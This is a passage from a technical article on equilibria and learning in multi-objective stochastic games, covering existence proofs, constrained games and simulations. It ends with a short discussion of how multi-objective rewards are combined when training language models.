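μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1.

A robot works between two depots, A and B. At each step it either moves to the other depot and earns (1, 0) for a delivery, or stays and earns (0, 1) for charging its battery. It is equally likely to start at either depot. With γ = 1/2, the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This example has only one player to keep the numbers small.

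| Policy | A, move | A, stay | B, move | B, stay | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always move from A, move from B with probability 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Move from A with probability 1/4, always move from B | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Move with probability 1/2 from either depot | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Move with probability 5/8 from either depot | 5/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 | (5/8, 3/8) |

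If the robot's utility is the product of its average deliveries and average charge, the top three policies are all optimal, with a utility of 1/4. The last policy has a slightly lower utility, about 0.234.

### Remembering past rewards under ESR

Suppose a task lasts two steps and the player's utility is the product of its total rewards. The first step yields (2, 0) or (0, 2), each with probability 1/2. At the second step, the player chooses between the same two vectors.

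The player gets a total of (2, 2), which has a utility of 4, by always choosing the objective it lacks. A player who can't remember the first reward gets (2, 2) only half the time, whatever probabilities it uses, and otherwise gets (4, 0) or (0, 4), which have a utility of 0. Its expected utility is therefore 2. Under SER, the player needs no memory, because choosing at random gives an expected total of (2, 2).

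Adding the accumulated rewards to the state solves the problem. In the enlarged game, a player gets nothing until the last step, when it receives a single number, the utility of its total rewards. If the number of steps is fixed, the players can solve an ordinary one-shot game at the last step for every state and every set of totals, then work backwards. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium at each step, so the whole game has one under ESR for any utility functions, including threshold functions.

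The enlarged state has to contain every player's reward totals, because a player's past rewards affect what it will do next and its opponents need to anticipate that. If the players can't see each other's rewards, the game still has an equilibrium, since there are finitely many complete plans, but the players can't find it by solving each state separately.

The cost is size. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to m, the total for one objective after t steps can take tm + 1 values. With n players and d objectives, each original state can turn into as many as

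(tm + 1)ⁿᵈ

states. For two players, two objectives and rewards from 0 to 4, that is 41⁴, or about 2.8 million, after ten steps. Some games need far fewer. In ten plays of the (Im)balancing act game, both players receive the same vector and its entries always sum to 4, so a single total with 41 possible values is enough.

Discounting makes the number of possible totals grow even faster because the order of rewards then matters. The (Im)balancing act game has five different reward vectors, so ten plays can produce 5¹⁰ sequences, almost 10 million, each of which may give a different discounted total. If the game never ends, the number of totals can be infinite. If utility is continuous, the players can still get close to an equilibrium by solving a long finite version, because sufficiently late rewards hardly change the total.

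### Averages over time under SER

Fix the other players' stationary policies. Let r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the vector that player *i* then expects from action aᵢ in state s, and μᵢ(s, aᵢ) the frequency with which it takes that action there. Its expected discounted payoff vector, to which it applies its utility function uᵢ, is

Vᵢ = Σ μᵢ(s, aᵢ) r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ),

summed over all states and all of its actions. This is linear in μᵢ, a fact that also underlies the proof about Pareto–Nash equilibria in Markov games.

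The player can't choose the frequencies freely. The time it spends in a state has to match the rate at which it arrives there, so for every state s′,

Σ μᵢ(s′, aᵢ) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s′) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) μᵢ(s, aᵢ).

Here μ₀ is the starting distribution and P̄ gives the transition probabilities when the other players' policies are fixed. The left sum is over the player's actions, and the right sum is over states and actions. These constraints are also linear, so any weighted average of two feasible occupancy measures is feasible.

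If uᵢ is concave, then uᵢ(Vᵢ) is concave in μᵢ. Games with this property are called convex Markov games, after the convex optimisation problem that each player faces. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) defines them more broadly, allowing utility to be any continuous function of the frequencies that is concave in the player's own frequencies. Utility can then also reward variety, imitation or fairness.

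Unlike ESR players, these players gain nothing from memory if everyone else uses a stationary policy. Each then faces a single-agent problem, in which every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, prove a version of this for games with very general state spaces, where each player's action contributes additively to the rewards and transition probabilities. An equilibrium in stationary policies therefore remains an equilibrium when players can use memory.

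### Why an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium exists if each player may draw a stationary policy at random at the start and then keep to it. This follows from Glicksberg's theorem, because utility varies continuously with the policies. The equilibrium is the stochastic-game version of a hierarchical equilibrium, so the result also covers players who prefer extremes.

Gemp and colleagues looked for an equilibrium in which each player uses one stationary policy, which they call a pure strategy even if it randomises between actions. The usual proof that such an equilibrium exists in Markov games, which A. M. Fink published in 1964, gives each state a value and then applies Kakutani's theorem. Both steps fail when utility is nonlinear.

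The Bellman equation, which gives the values, no longer holds. In the depot example, whether the robot should always move from A depends on how often it moves from B, so what happens after a move from A is not enough to determine the move's value.

Kakutani's theorem requires every set of best responses to be convex, but the robot's best policies don't form a convex set. If it moves from A with probability x and from B with probability y, its best policies are exactly those with

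xy = 1/4.

The policies (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1) both satisfy this equation, but their average, (5/8, 5/8), does not. Averaging their occupancy measures gives 1/4 for every state and action, which corresponds to the optimal policy (1/2, 1/2). The set of best responses is convex in occupancy measures but not in policies, because the robot visits the two depots at different rates under the two policies.

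Working only with occupancy measures doesn't help, because the frequencies a player can choose depend on the other players' policies. Gemp and colleagues give a two-player example in which the midpoint of two possible combinations of occupancy measures is impossible.

The proof instead uses a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1952, which needs best responses to form a contractible set. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving itself. The curve xy = 1/4 is contractible, because every point can slide along it to (1/2, 1/2), whereas a circle is not. Any convex set is contractible. When the players reach every state with positive probability, translating occupancy measures into policies deforms the set of best responses continuously, so the set stays contractible. The best utility a player can get also varies continuously with the other players'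 policies. Debreu's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

The proof uses concavity only to show that each agent's set of best responses, expressed as occupancy measures, is convex, and quasiconcavity is enough for that. With a single state, an occupancy measure is a mixed strategy, and the result reduces to the earlier existence theorem for one-shot games.

### Equilibria found by computer

To find these equilibria, Gemp and colleagues use gradient descent to minimise an upper bound on exploitability, the most that any player can gain by deviating. They add a small bonus for varied behaviour and gradually reduce it. Their program is given the rules of the game and sets every player's policy. It is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and finding one is already hard in ordinary Markov games.

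In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3 and mutual defection gives each 1/3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. The players remember only the previous round. Gemp and colleagues tried two other methods that ended in permanent defection, which gives each player 1/3, while their own method found a policy that gives each player 0.47. In another run, they replaced the bonus for variety with a penalty for departing from the behaviour of human subjects. The table gives the probability of cooperating.

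| Previous round | With a bonus for variety | With a penalty for departing from human play | Human subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Only the other player defected | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Only this player defected | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Both defected | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The human policy earns 0.46 per player, but a player could gain up to 0.47 by deviating from it. The program found a similar policy that earns 0.48, and a player could gain at most 0.00014 by deviating from that one. In both runs the extra term shrinks during the search, so the result is close to an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The nonlinear utility mainly affects which of that game's many equilibria the program reaches.

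Two other experiments keep the nonlinear term throughout, so they are better evidence about players who really have nonlinear preferences. In one, two people choose each day between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Going together is worth 3 to the one who prefers that composer and 2 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing. Each player's utility also falls by the square of the difference between the long-run frequencies with which they attend each concert together. In all ten runs, both players chose their own favourite 60% of the time, regardless of what had happened the day before, and neither could gain more than 0.000025 by deviating.

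This outcome is fair but wasteful. The two attend the same concert only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each. Taking turns would equalise attendance almost perfectly and give each of them 2.5. It would also be stable, since anyone who broke the pattern would spend an evening alone. So even when an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, a search may not find a good one.

In the other experiment, two warehouse robots collect packages from a shared pickup point, where moving fast is dangerous if both are there. Each robot is rewarded for deliveries but loses 100 times the amount by which its frequency of fast moves when both are there exceeds 10%. This is SER with two objectives and a concave utility function. With the penalty, the robots moved fast 42% of the time when they met at the pickup point, compared with 69% without it. The largest possible gain from deviating was 0.034 with the penalty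 and 0.001 without.

### Equilibria as points where no small change helps

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that equilibria exist in a wider class of games, where a player's utility may also depend on the other players' occupancy measures. In a team of patrolling robots, for example, each robot's utility may depend on the areas the team covers together. Utility must be differentiable and jointly concave in all the occupancy measures.

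The main step is to show that if a player can gain by a large change of policy, it can also gain by a small one. Specifically, the gain from any deviation is at most a constant C times the largest improvement estimated from the slope of the player's utility at the current policies. A set of policies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no player's utility slopes upwards in any direction the player can move.

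Suppose every player takes a small step up its own slope, moving back to the nearest valid policy if the step goes outside the valid set. This rule is a continuous map from combinations of policies to combinations of policies. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some combination unchanged, and that combination is an equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem isn't needed, because the rule gives one result instead of a set of best responses.

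The constant C can be large. The paper's general bound is 1/((1 − γ)p), where p is the smallest starting probability of any state, so with γ = 0.99 and four equally likely starting states it is 400. Quasiconcavity isn't enough for this proof. For example, the product xy has zero slope at (0, 0), so a player who receives (0, 0) may see no benefit in a small change even if it could switch to (1, 1).

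Barakat and colleagues also state that these games always have a Markov-perfect equilibrium, a single set of stationary policies that is an equilibrium from every starting state. This is true when utility is linear, but the depot robot is a counterexample for nonlinear utility. Suppose its two objectives are the discounted time it spends at A and at B, and its utility is their product, so it does best by spending half its discounted time at each. When γ = 1/2, the first step accounts for half the total. If the robot starts at A, it has to leave at once and then stay at B forever. If it starts at B, it has to leave B at once, so no stationary policy is optimal from both starting states.

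The published proof finds a separate policy for each starting state but doesn't show that one policy works for all. A remark in the paper would close this gap if an equilibrium for one starting distribution were also an equilibrium for every other, but that isn't always true. A robot that moves with probability 1/2 divides its time evenly only if it is equally likely to start at either depot. If it nearly always starts at A, it spends almost three quarters of its time there. An equilibrium still exists for any given starting distribution, but a forecast for such players has to specify where the game began, and a player who reconsiders its plan halfway through may want to change it.

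For potential games, where one function tracks every player's gain from deviating, Barakat and colleagues also bound the number of updates and samples that learning takes. If the players know the exact slopes, the number of updates they need to bring the average gain from deviating below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². If they have to estimate the slopes from samples, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when a simulator can start from any state and as 1/ε⁵ when they can only play the game from its usual start. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many samples with the simulator and 32 times as many without it. Few stochastic games are potential games, apart from those where all players share one utility.

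The opposite case is a game between two players with directly opposed utilities. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy-gradient methods, which adjust each policy along an estimated slope, can reach an approximate equilibrium in such games. The number of updates and samples is at most polynomial in 1/ε, the number of states, the total number of actions and 1/(1 − γ). Following the slopes alone can make the policies cycle, even in a one-state game with linear utilities. The paper's method prevents this by adding a small term that gives one player a unique best response, which then changes smoothly with the other player's policy.

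This theorem does not apply to the (Im)balancing act game, even though whatever raises one player's utility lowers the other's. The theorem requires each player's utility to be concave in that player's own occupancy measure, and only player 2's utility meets this condition.

### Players who prefer extremes

The (Im)balancing act game is a stochastic game with one state, so a stationary policy is a mixed strategy that the player uses at every step. The proof for the one-shot game also shows that this game has no equilibrium in stationary policies under SER. The existence theorems for single stationary policies therefore can't extend to all convex utilities.

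Policies with memory don't restore an exact equilibrium. Suppose the players can see past actions. As before, L, M and R add 0, 1 and 2 to the second objective, and the payoffs balance when the two players' discounted average contributions to it sum to 2. Whatever player 1's policy is, the expected sum is at most 2 if player 2 always plays L and at least 2 if it always plays R. Player 2 can therefore make the expected sum exactly 2 by choosing one of these two plans at random, with suitable probabilities. So in equilibrium the payoffs would have to balance, which gives player 1 a utility of 8.

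But player 1 could switch to always playing L or always playing R. To keep the balance, player 2 would have to play R at every step against the first switch and L at every step against the second. Player 2 chooses its first action before seeing any of player 1's, so that action can't meet both requirements. At least one of the switches therefore gives player 1 more than 8, and no equilibrium exists.

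Memory does remove almost all of the incentive to deviate. Let player 1 always play M. Let player 2 start with M and then answer player 1's previous action with its opposite: R after L, L after R, and M after M. The payoffs balance, so player 2 has the highest utility it can get. If player 1 switches to a policy that adds x on average, the sum departs from 2 by only (1 − γ)(x − 1), so player 1 can gain at most

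2(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the possible gain from deviating from this pair of policies is 0.0002, whereas with stationary policies some player can always gain at least 2/3. If the players value long-run averages without discounting, the possible gain from deviating from this pair falls to zero, so the pair is an exact equilibrium, with utilities of 8 and 4. The missing equilibrium is therefore much less of a problem for players who meet repeatedly and can observe each other than it is in the one-shot game.

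### Minimum thresholds on averages

A commuter may want the cheapest travel that is on time at least 75% of the time on average. Theorems for continuous utility don't cover such a threshold, but the average on-time rate is linear in the commuter's occupancy measure, so the threshold can become a linear constraint. The commuter then solves a linear program to minimise average cost subject to that constraint.

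Games between such players are called constrained Markov games. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) credits the model to Altman and Shwartz (2000). In a constrained equilibrium, every player meets its own constraints, and no player can do better with another policy that also meets them. This is the same as an ordinary equilibrium under SER if each player regards missing a threshold as worse than anything else.

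Existence proofs usually assume the Slater condition, which requires each player to have some policy that meets its constraints with room to spare, whatever policies the others use. Without it, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose a courier likes to speed but has to keep its expected number of fines at zero. A police officer gains 1/2 from a patrol that catches the courier speeding and loses 1/2 from one that doesn't. If the officer ever patrols, the courier can never speed, so the officer would rather stay at home. If the officer never patrols, the courier always speeds, so the officer would rather patrol.

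The courier can always meet its limit of zero fines by never speeding, but it cannot go below that limit. If it may instead average 0.1 fines a day, an equilibrium exists in which the courier speeds half the time and the officer patrols on 20% of days. Reducing the allowance reduces the patrols in proportion, but the courier still speeds half the time. When the allowance reaches zero, the patrols stop and the courier's best response jumps to always speeding. The Slater condition rules out jumps like this.

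Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, prove that a constrained equilibrium in stationary policies exists under the Slater condition and some technical continuity assumptions. It remains an equilibrium even when players can deviate to policies with memory, and the theorem includes discounted games as a special case. The Slater condition is demanding because it has to hold even against opponents who act against their own interests. If other drivers could block every route on half of all days, the commuter's 75% target would fail the condition, even if no driver would want to block them.

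Shared constraints cause a different problem. Alatur and colleagues give a one-state example in which two agents receive the same reward: 3 if both choose their first action, 4 if both choose their second and 2 otherwise. The probability that both choose the second action may not exceed one half. With independent policies, they do best when each chooses it with probability 0.71, which gives an average reward of 3.09.

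A common way to handle a constraint is to add a penalty for using up the allowance and then solve the game without the constraint. With a single agent, the right penalty gives the correct optimal value. Here, the best penalty gives a predicted value of 3.5, which the agents could achieve only by tossing a shared coin and both following it. Under that penalty, it also looks optimal for both agents to always choose the second action, although this breaks the constraint on every play.

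Alatur and colleagues therefore start from policies that meet the constraints and let one agent at a time improve its policy. In potential games with a fixed number of steps, this leads to an approximate equilibrium, and their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the slack in the constraints. The equilibrium need not be the best one. If both agents in the example start with their first action, they keep playing it and get a reward of 3, because either agent switching alone would lower the reward to 2.

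## What learning agents do in these games

Players have no reason to leave an equilibrium, but that does not explain how they would reach one. In most of the simulations in this section, agents know neither the payoff table nor the other player's utility function, and learn by playing the same game thousands of times. All the simulations use SER. Under ESR, an agent can convert each payoff vector into utility as it arrives and then use any standard learning method.

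### Learning a vector for each action

In the 2020 simulations by Rădulescu and colleagues, each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the payoff vector it gets from each action a. After playing a and receiving the vector p, it applies the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.05 [p − Q(a)],

which moves the estimate 5% of the way towards the new payoff. A numerical optimiser then finds the mixed strategy whose estimated average vector has the highest utility. The agent follows this strategy, except that it picks a random action 10% of the time at first and gradually less often.

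The agents played each of three games 10,000 times in each of 100 runs. In the (Im)balancing act game, they kept cycling among a few combinations of actions, mostly (L, R), (R, L) and (M, M). All three give the balanced vector (2, 2), so player 2 often got its preferred outcome.

The agents did settle in the three-action game with payoffs (4, 1) at (L, L), (3, 2) at (M, M) and (1, 3) at (R, R). In about 95% of the last 1,000 plays they were in one of these three cells, least often (R, R). Only (M, M) is an exact equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

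Some runs also included a shared signal, which the agents had to obey for the first 500 plays and could then ignore. In the three-action game, a signal that recommended (L, L) or (M, M) with equal probability raised average utilities from 13.98 and 4.38 to 14.99 and 5, partly by keeping the agents away from (R, R), where the utilities are only 10 and 3.

The higher figures match the average utility of single plays, which is (17 + 13)/2 = 15 for player 1 and (4 + 6)/2 = 5 for player 2. If the signal changes at every play, utilities under SER are computed from the average vector, (3.5, 1.5), which gives 14.5 for player 1 and 5.25 for player 2. Both players still gain from the signal, but by different amounts.

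### What the agents may have missed

In the (Im)balancing act game, the agents kept following the article's persistent signal, which Rădulescu and colleagues took as support for their claim that the signal is an equilibrium. But player 2 could have gained by mixing M and R, and its optimiser could evaluate such mixtures.

Slow learning is a likely explanation. Player 2 had to play M for the first 500 plays, so it could learn about R only from later random choices. The schedule gives about 100 random choices, of which about 33 are R. If the estimates start at zero, player 2 has to try R about 42 times before its estimate for R is high enough to make mixing look worthwhile. Most runs would therefore end before player 2 detected the gain from mixing.

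In the version of the game without M, the signal recommends all four combinations equally often, and the agents played them equally often. This doesn't show that player 2 obeyed the signal, because the frequencies would have been the same if player 2 had ignored it and tossed a fair coin at every play.

### No equilibrium, a failed search or a cycle

When agents keep changing their strategies, the game may have no equilibrium. This is one of three possible explanations, and each needs different evidence.

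| Finding | What establishes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No equilibrium exists | A proof that covers every pair of strategies | The (Im)balancing act game under SER |
| The learner missed an equilibrium | A known equilibrium that some runs fail to reach | The same game without R |
| Play follows a predictable cycle | A repeating sequence of strategies | Two agents that take turns playing their preferred equilibria |

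Cycling does not prove that a game has no equilibrium. In matching pennies, an ordinary single-objective game, players who take turns choosing a pure best response cycle forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

A steady average does not prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) found that utilities averaged over 100 runs levelled off even in games without an equilibrium. Individual runs were still cycling, but at different points in the cycle, so the ups and downs cancelled out.

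They also found that the agents sometimes failed to reach an existing equilibrium. Without action R, the (Im)balancing act game has one equilibrium, in which player 1 plays L, player 2 plays M and both receive (3, 1). In several runs, player 1 kept playing M instead, which gives (2, 2) and lowers its utility from 10 to 8.

Röpke and colleagues suggest that lopsided payoffs are harder to learn because they look attractive only once the estimates are fairly accurate. Their agents start with estimates of zero and move them 1% of the way towards each new payoff. Suppose player 2 always plays M and player 1 already knows that M gives (2, 2). Player 1's estimate for L must reach 89% of (3, 1) before L looks better, which takes about 224 plays of L. An agent that already favours M may rarely play L that many times.

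### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has used each action, treats those frequencies as the other's mixed strategy, and plays a best response. Röpke and colleagues adapted this method to SER in their 2023 article on single- and multi-objective games. In their version, the players know the payoff table and their own utility functions. Each player stores only one counter for each of the other's actions, whereas an earlier method for continuous games stores a growing list of past strategies.

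Finding the best response is the difficult step. In an ordinary game, or under SER with quasiconvex utility, a player only has to compare its pure actions. With other utility functions, the best response may be a mixture of actions, and utility may have several local maxima across the possible mixtures. A local search can stop at a maximum that isn't the highest, so the algorithm needs a global search.

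In the pricing game between two firms, for example, if one firm charges 22.99, the other earns about 724 at a price of 2.17, 573 at a price of 8 and 673 at a price of 22.99. A search that starts near 22.99 and takes only small steps that raise earnings never reaches the more profitable price of 2.17.

Röpke and colleagues ran the algorithm 1,000 times for 200 rounds each. In the polynomial game, where players choose numbers between −1 and 1, it came close to the equilibrium after about 100 rounds and kept improving. In the pricing game with prices from 1 to 30, it settled on one of the two equilibria after about 150 rounds, and random choices early in the run largely determined which one.

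With a minimum price of 4, every run ended at the false equilibrium that this limit creates, where both firms charge 22.99 and earn 673. A firm that cut its price to 4 would earn only about 637, so the algorithm correctly solved the game it was given, but the price range made that game different from the intended one.

The firms earn more in total at the false equilibrium, 1,346.8 compared with 1,333.3 in either of the original equilibria, and the firm that earns less gets 673 instead of 609. Röpke and colleagues note that such results may interest people who design market rules.

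Fictitious play does not always converge, even in ordinary games. This version also looks for only one mixed strategy per player, so it can't find hierarchical equilibria that need a random draw between mixed strategies.

### Predicting how the other agent will learn

Fictitious play assumes that the other player will keep acting as it has in the past, which is a poor assumption if that player is also learning. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) tested agents that try to predict how their opponent will change. The work extends a 2020 conference paper by Zhang and co-authors.

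The agents played five games 3,000 times in each of 30 runs, with the utility functions from the (Im)balancing act game. The study compares three kinds of agent:

- A basic agent adjusts its action probabilities in whichever direction raises the utility of its average vector, and treats the opponent as part of the environment.
- A modelling agent also estimates the opponent's current strategy from 100 observed actions.
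- A learning-aware agent also predicts the opponent's next change of strategy. Because it does not know the opponent's utility function, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the opponent's past changes.

In games with equilibria, the agents usually reached one. When there were several and only one agent modelled its opponent, play ended more often at the equilibrium that agent preferred. In a benchmark where both agents knew each other's strategies and utility functions, they reached the equilibria in 98% to 99% of the final plays. Looking more steps ahead gave no consistent advantage.

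In the (Im)balancing act game, basic and modelling agents mostly ended at (L, R) or (R, L), which suits player 2. With LOLAM, a type of learning-aware agent, player 1 instead played L and R about equally often, and player 2 settled on M. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as an approximate correlated equilibrium that the agents found without a signal.

The frequencies match the only persistent signal that both players would obey even if they could use mixed strategies. But if player 1 draws L or R anew each time it plays, it could gain by always playing L.

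Two features of the learning method may explain why player 1 doesn't switch. When player 2 always plays M, player 1's utility curve is lowest at an even mixture of L and R. The slope there is zero, so an agent that follows the slope doesn't move. A learning-aware agent may also expect player 2 to answer a shift towards L with a shift towards R, which would cancel the gain. The compromise therefore depends on how the agents learn, and a player that computed its best response would abandon it.

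Learning speed also affected the outcome. In a game where player 1 prefers (L, L) and player 2 prefers (M, M), LOLAM faced a faster learning-aware agent and often adapted to the action that agent had already settled on, which helped the faster agent get its preferred equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing act game, learning faster hurt player 1, because it quickly settled on L or R and player 2 then restored the balance by playing the opposite action. This agrees with the earlier result that each player in that game does better by moving second.

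### Announcing actions and taking turns

An agent can also commit to an action openly. In the 2021 experiments by Röpke and colleagues, the two agents take turns as leader and follower. The leader announces something about its strategy before each play, and the follower can respond. The study compares four sets of rules:

- Cooperative action: the leader announces its next action. Each agent has a single strategy for both roles, which limits how far it can exploit the other.
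- Self-interested action: the leader announces its next action, but each agent learns one strategy for leading and a separate response to every announcement.
- Cooperative policy: the leader announces the probabilities of all its actions.
- Optional communication: the leader also learns whether to announce anything.

The agents played five games 5,000 times in each of 100 runs, with the same two utility functions as in the opponent-modelling study. Röpke and colleagues changed some payoffs from earlier work so that the pure equilibria would be exact. In one of the resulting games, both players receive these vectors:

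| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

Both (L, L) and (M, M) are equilibria. The first is worth 17 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and the second is worth 13 and 6. Without communication, most runs ended at (M, M), the equilibrium player 1 likes less. Early on, before player 2 has learned anything, it chooses its two actions about equally often, so player 1 averages payoffs of (2.5, 1.25) from L and (3, 1.5) from M. M is better on both objectives, so player 1 comes to play M, and player 2 then does too.

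The cooperative rules made learning moderately faster in games with equilibria. In games without equilibria, they kept utilities closer to a compromise during learning. Under the self-interested rules, agents often learned to alternate between L and M. Player 1 announced L when it led, player 2 announced M when it led, and both players played the announced action.

Röpke and colleagues call such a pattern a cyclic Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own sequence of strategies. They take the concept from earlier work on Markov games. The alternation here qualifies because any change by one player alone would lower that player's utility. It gives the same average vector, (3.5, 1.5), as the changing signal in the three-action game.

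Players who like balance between their objectives gain more from alternating. In another example from the article, both players receive (10, 2) if they both choose A, (2, 10) if they both choose B and (0, 0) otherwise, and each player's utility is the product of the two numbers. The table compares three ways of playing.

| How they play | Average vector | Utility for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both always choose A | (10, 2) | 20 |
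| Each tosses its own fair coin at every play | (3, 3) | 9 |
| They alternate between A and B together | (6, 6) | 36 |

If the players choose their actions by tossing separate coins, they get (0, 0) half the time. Taking turns gives them the same balance without that loss, because both players know what to play from whose turn it is.

The (Im)balancing act game has no cyclic equilibrium of this kind either. Under SER, only each player's average contribution over the whole cycle matters, and the original proof that no equilibrium exists applies to those averages. The agents' changing strategies in that game are therefore not a cyclic equilibrium, even when the same combinations recur.

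When communication was optional, some pairs still learned to take turns. One agent always announced its action when it led, and the pair played one equilibrium. The other stayed silent when it led, and the pair played the other equilibrium. Other pairs either always communicated or never did, depending on which had worked first. The communication rate averaged about 50% in both games with several equilibria, but this average combined runs with very different habits.

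*Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) reports that a follow-up study showed cyclic equilibria can be rational in multi-objective games. This suggests that agents might alternate in some games, but in the simulations they do not reliably learn to do so.

### Public goods

In a public goods game, each player can keep its coins or put them in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and divides the result equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With two players and an *f* between 1 and 2, both end up with more coins if both contribute than if neither does, but each gets more by keeping its own coins, whatever the other does.

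Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, split the payoff into two objectives, a player's share of the pot and the coins it kept. Each player's utility is

u = (share of the pot)^β + coins kept.

They call a player with β below 1 risk-averse and one with β above 1 risk-seeking. Their agents learn independently and follow SER.

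A small case shows what β does. Suppose there are two players with four coins each. If they contribute with probabilities *p* and *q*, the first player's utility for a single play is

(2*f*(*p* + *q*))^β + 4(1 − *p*).

The table gives this player's best response for three values of *f* that Orzan and colleagues use as examples.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ***f* = 0.5** | Contribute at most 2% of the time | Never contribute | Never contribute |
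| ***f* = 1.5** | Contribute at most 5% of the time | Never contribute | Always contribute |
| ***f* = 2.5** | Contribute at most 8% of the time | Always contribute | Always contribute |

At *f* = 2.5, a player with linear utility always contributes, while one with β = 0.5 almost never does. At *f* = 1.5, a player with β = 2 does best by contributing, even if the other player keeps everything.

In learning experiments, Orzan and colleagues likewise found that risk-averse utilities strongly reduced cooperation, whether or not the agents were uncertain about *f*. When the agents were uncertain, risk-seeking utilities increased cooperation in games where keeping the coins is the dominant strategy.

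The word "risk" is misleading here. Under SER, a player applies its utility function to its expected share, so it is indifferent between a certain share of 3 and an equal chance of 0 or 6. β measures how quickly utility rises with the average share. Modelling attitudes to risk in the usual sense would require ESR.

The result also depends on the units. If the same four coins count as one unit, a player with β = 2 and *f* = 1.5 contributes only when the other player contributes more than about 39% of the time, instead of always. So part of what looks like an attitude to risk reflects how the choice of units weights shared wealth against private wealth.

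### Benchmarks for larger games

Most of these experiments use payoff tables with two or three actions per player. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) provides a library of 13 larger environments with several agents and objectives. In one, drivers choose routes and trade travel time against cost. In another, drones must stay close to a target without colliding. Others include board games with up to 20 objectives, and a beach where visitors care about crowding and the mix of people. Most of the environments have states, and some hide part of the state from the agents.

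The library makes it easier to compare algorithms, but it does not define which solutions they should find. If agents share a reward and the utility function is unknown, researchers can measure the quality and variety of the trade-offs an algorithm finds. If each agent has its own rewards and an unknown utility function, Felten and colleagues know of few methods for finding equilibria or evaluating the results. Most work on agents with known individual utility functions has used one-shot games.

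One of the library's tools turns each reward vector into a weighted sum so that researchers can use ordinary multi-agent algorithms. This makes utility linear, which removes the difference between ESR and SER, so tests with the tool provide little evidence about agents with nonlinear utility.

The article's formal definition of a Pareto–Nash set also differs from the equilibrium described earlier. It excludes a joint policy exactly when another joint policy would make some agent better off and none worse off, even if several agents would have to change at once to reach it. In a prisoner's dilemma with one objective, this definition accepts mutual cooperation and rejects mutual defection, although only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm could therefore score well by this definition and still produce policies that individual agents could gain by abandoning.

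## Predicting how AI systems with several values will interact

The learners in the previous section followed utility functions that researchers had written down. Nobody has written one down for a commercial language model. Its developer trains it to be helpful, honest and safe, among other things, and an analyst has to work out from its training and behaviour how it trades these off. Before the theory gives any forecast, the analyst needs to know the following about each system:

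| What to find out | Why the forecast depends on it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether it values single outcomes or averages | If all players value outcomes, a finite one-shot game always has an equilibrium. If some value averages, it may not |
| Whether it prefers balance or extremes | Among players who value averages, a continuous taste for balance guarantees an equilibrium |
| Whether it can keep to one random draw or follow a shared signal | Either can restore stability when a player prefers extremes |
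| Whose utility it serves | The user, the developer and the operator (a business that builds a product on the model) may judge the same behaviour differently |

### Rewards that add up

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, one or more reward models score it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When there are several scores, developers usually add them. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a standard approach in GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies in the area combine the rewards into a single number.

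With a weighted sum, ESR and SER agree, so a trainer who adds rewards never has to choose between them.

Training does not always apply the weights a developer sets. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two responses, and each of two equally weighted rewards is 0 or 1. The better response gets the same credit whether it scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other. *GDPO* (2026), a method from NVIDIA, standardises each reward separately before adding them, so a response that scores higher on both gets twice as much credit before a final rescaling. But this also gives a reward on which the responses barely differ as much weight as one on which they differ widely.

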